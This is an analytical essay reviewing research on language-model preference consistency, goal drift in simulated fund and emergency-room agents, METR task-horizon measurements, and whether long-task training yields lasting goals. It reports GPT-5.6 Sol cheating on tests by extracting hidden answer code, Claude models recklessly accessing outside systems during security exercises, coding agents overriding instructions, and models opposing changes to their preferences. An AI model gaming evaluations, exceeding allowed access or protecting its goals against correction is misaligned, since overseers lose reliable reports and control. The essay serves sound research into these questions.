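Some of language models' preferences change with how a question is presented. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether 30 models made the same choices between short-term and long-term options when the order, labels or framing changed. Most models gave nearly the same answers at some time horizons when the labels changed from a and b to x and y. Changing the framing shifted some models' share of long-term choices by more than 20 percentage points and left others almost unchanged.

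*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared the effect of wording with the effect of deployment context, the setting in which people use the model. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B compare 15 countries on various traits and ranked the countries from its answers. Rewording the questions significantly changed 8.9 per cent of the countries' positions, while changing the context changed 35.6 per cent. However, the researchers repeated each comparison 20 times, so they could detect small movements. On subjective traits, a country moved by about one place on average between contexts.

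Whether a change in ranking is inconsistent depends on whether the model has a good reason for it. A model that ranks countries for a travel site has good reason to rank them differently for a bank, just as a person has good reason to rank a sandwich higher when hungry. A paraphrase gives the model no such reason, so the 8.9 per cent figure for paraphrases is better evidence of inconsistency than the 35.6 per cent figure for changes of setting.

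Models' principles can also differ from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles models endorsed in general terms with their choices in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that these scenarios were hypothetical too. A model told that it controls a runaway trolley is still only answering a question, since it has little reason to think anyone will be hurt.

The size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on whether models may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the two correlated more strongly when models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions, because this filtered out weak preferences. When models could also be neutral about the concrete scenarios, many consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to near zero or below.

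Forced choices may therefore produce preferences that models don't otherwise have. A neutral answer could mean a model is indifferent or has a preferential gap, like the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Researchers could tell the two apart by slightly improving one option, like adding a dollar to the egg.

Even a stable preference might not motivate a model to do anything. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect, whereas a person who wanted the reward would usually try harder. If that result holds for newer models, a fitted utility function describes how a model answers comparisons but is much less useful for predicting what it will work for.

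### Does an agent keep the goal it is given?

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise its profits. Over 30 steps, each a trading quarter, the models also saw messages urging them to favour low-emission companies. The researchers measured *goal drift*, or departure from the assigned goal, as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money serving the rival goal)/total budget

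A fund with 70 per cent of its money in profitable stocks and 30 per cent in low-emission ones scores 0.3. A fund that has moved entirely into low-emission stocks scores 1, and one that has invested nothing scores 0.5.

The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, showed little or no drift. But when the newer models took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini and could see the record of its drift, several drifted too. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but still struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the fund experiments.

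The same models drifted less in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Drift was the share of insured-uninsured pairs in the wrong order. Two patients of each kind make four such pairs, so a queue with one uninsured patient ahead of both insured ones scores 2/4, or 0.5. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under the same kind of pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than running a fund.

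#### Copying the past

An earlier study by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), *Technical Report*, suggests why a record of drift is so influential. They designed the fund simulation and tested four models from 2024. In one version, the agent had to pursue profits for a while as a means to cutting emissions, then return to cutting emissions. The researchers compared its investments with those of an agent that had pursued the assigned goal from the start. If the agent that had pursued the assigned goal throughout put 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that served that goal, and the agent that had switched put in 60 per cent, the drift was 0.2.

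All four models drifted more after pursuing profits for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. An agent that won't give up the profits may seem to have turned a means into an end, like someone saving for a house who becomes a miser.

Arike and colleagues found some evidence for a simpler explanation, that the agents were continuing a pattern. When they replaced the period of profit-seeking with one long message that repeated a single token, the agents drifted much less in most cases, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, even though they showed no goal. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were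 not statistically significant.

#### Adjustment or loss?

Drift would be useful if the agent were responding to news relevant to its goal. A fund manager who sells an oil company's shares after hearing of a lawsuit still wants profits and has only switched activities. The researchers ruled this out by making the two goals mutually exclusive, so buying stocks for the rival goal could not serve the assigned one. Copying meaningless replies can't be a useful response to anything either. This kind of drift therefore does not support premise 1, that shifting motivation helps bounded agents in changing environments.

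Some apparent goal drift may be misunderstanding. In several of Menon and colleagues' experiments, agents invested new money correctly but didn't sell what the fund already held. Arike and colleagues had also found that agents drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks. When told explicitly that the whole budget included existing holdings, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting, so it had probably kept its goal all along but misread how much the goal required.

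In other cases, a model seems to break an instruction in favor of something it values more. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of conflicting values. The agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to break instructions that protected either. Violations tended to increase as the work went on, particularly under pressure.

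A drift score measures obedience to the instruction, so it can't by itself show whether an agent's deeper goals have changed. An agent that sacrifices its assigned goal to protect security every time is unreliable for its user, but it is consistent in what it prioritizes. Similarly, an emergency room agent that moves a dying, uninsured patient to the front would be scored as having drifted, though many people would say it had behaved better.

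### How long a task can models finish?

Keeping to a goal under pressure is only part of finishing a long job. The usual measure of how long a job a model can finish comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task it would complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so this figure is not the time GPT-5 spent working alone.

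The newest models are largely beyond the range that the test can measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

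| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

A task can be long without being demanding in this sense. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems could be split among a thousand people, so they are a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that only someone who remembers what they have already tried can understand.

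*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of 77 long computing tasks, provides similar evidence. Its tests of 15 leading models suggest that, as well as reasoning well at each step, an agent has to keep working productively, preserve its progress and turn partial solutions into finished ones.

These tasks therefore require an agent to stick to its assignment while staying flexible about almost everything else. An agent debugging a program will fail if it keeps pursuing its first theory or forgets which fault it was supposed to fix. Dropping a theory that hasn't worked is activity switching, like a forager leaving a depleted patch.

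A model can do harm by pursuing even a temporary goal too persistently. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examined four cases where its Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The company concluded that the models had been reckless, in that they tended to keep trying to complete the exercise even when this could do harm. It found no evidence that they had any goal beyond the assigned task.

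### An assigned task and a lasting goal

A temporary bookkeeper might work for one company on Monday and for its rival on Tuesday. Each day she persists until the books balance, but balancing them is not a terminal goal of hers, and she drops each job when it ends. If she has a terminal goal, it lasts from one job to the next, such as doing good work or supporting her family.

A language model's tasks may be temporary in the same way. The instruction is in the prompt, and the next user can replace it. A terminal goal that survived the change would have to come from the model's training or from notes it carried over. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals from the prompt. So neither a long time horizon nor a low drift score is evidence of a lasting terminal goal. Anthropic's cases showed no other goals, but this is only weak evidence against a lasting one, because a model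 working on a task might have no occasion to show it.

Some results do suggest that models have lasting preferences. The coding agents' concern for security and privacy persisted despite instructions against it. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models how they would rate a future in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to be more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. We would expect this from Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to protect their goals. But the models were only comparing descriptions, and the researchers say the results don't show that models actively resist such changes.

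Wang and colleagues gave models up to ten turns to do whatever they liked with a computer and the internet. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured mathematical pictures, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more and covered more topics in a session. None of this looks like the pursuit of one overriding goal, but ten turns leave little room to pursue one, and a model could hide such a goal by choosing unrelated activities.

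### What training for long tasks selects for

Training on long tasks could produce at least three kinds of agent. One pursues a goal it learned during training in every later task. Another adopts the goal in its current instruction and changes its subgoals to fit. A third has habits that depend on what its surroundings look like. All three could finish the same task equally well, but they should respond differently when researchers change the conditions.

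| Change | Agent with a lasting goal | Agent that follows the current instruction | Agent with habits tied to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction halfway through | Serves its old goal where it can | Switches | Carries on as before |
| Another agent's record of drift | Keeps its goal | Keeps the assigned goal | Copies the drift |
| Unrelated task | Still serves its old goal where it can | Drops the old task | Repeats old behaviour if the setting looks familiar |

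Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instruction to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as agents that follow the current instruction should. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched.

An agent that keeps seeking profits after its instructions change could be protecting a goal or just continuing a pattern it sees. Qwen3-235B's behaviour fits the second explanation better, because it also followed GPT-4o-mini's record away from profits while still instructed to maximise them. An agent protecting profits wouldn't do that. Reasoning seems to help models break such patterns, at least in some model families.

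Training may also favour agents that follow the current instruction. Suppose developers train an agent on 1,000 tasks, with instructions to raise profits in half of them and cut emissions in the other half, and no action does both. An agent with a fixed goal of raising profits can succeed at 500 tasks at most, while one that adopts the goal it is given each time can succeed at all 1,000. The second agent's goals change from task to task, but they are consistent with a higher-order objective of following instructions.

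This argument counts only against goals that suit some tasks and not others. An agent that wanted a high score for its own sake could also succeed at all 1,000 tasks. If the grader missed its cheating on 50 tasks that an honest agent would fail, this agent would score better than the honest one. Training would then select for a lasting goal that nobody had assigned. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is what we would expect from such an agent, but it could also be a habit that appears in anything resembling a test. METR notes that a task's wording and the instructions around it can affect how often models cheat.

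Current evidence suggests that training on long tasks mainly produces flexible subgoals under a fixed instruction, and that habits tied to context are a common weakness. There is less evidence for a lasting terminal goal, and the candidates are broad, such as getting a high score or protecting security. The models in the drift studies are about a year old or older, and reasoning has become more common since then, so the habits may already be weaker.

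Better evidence would come from testing the same model before and after it trains on long tasks, which none of these drift studies did. Researchers could also give a model unrelated assignments that each contain a small opportunity to serve the suspected goal by doing the assignment less well. If the model took those opportunities across many settings and wordings, and found new ways to serve the goal when researchers blocked the old ones, habit would be a poor explanation. To test for score-seeking, researchers could vary whether anyone will grade the work and tell the model which is the case. A model whose goal is the score should work less hard when told that no one will grade it, provided it believes this, while a model whose goal is to follow its instruction should work equally hard either way.
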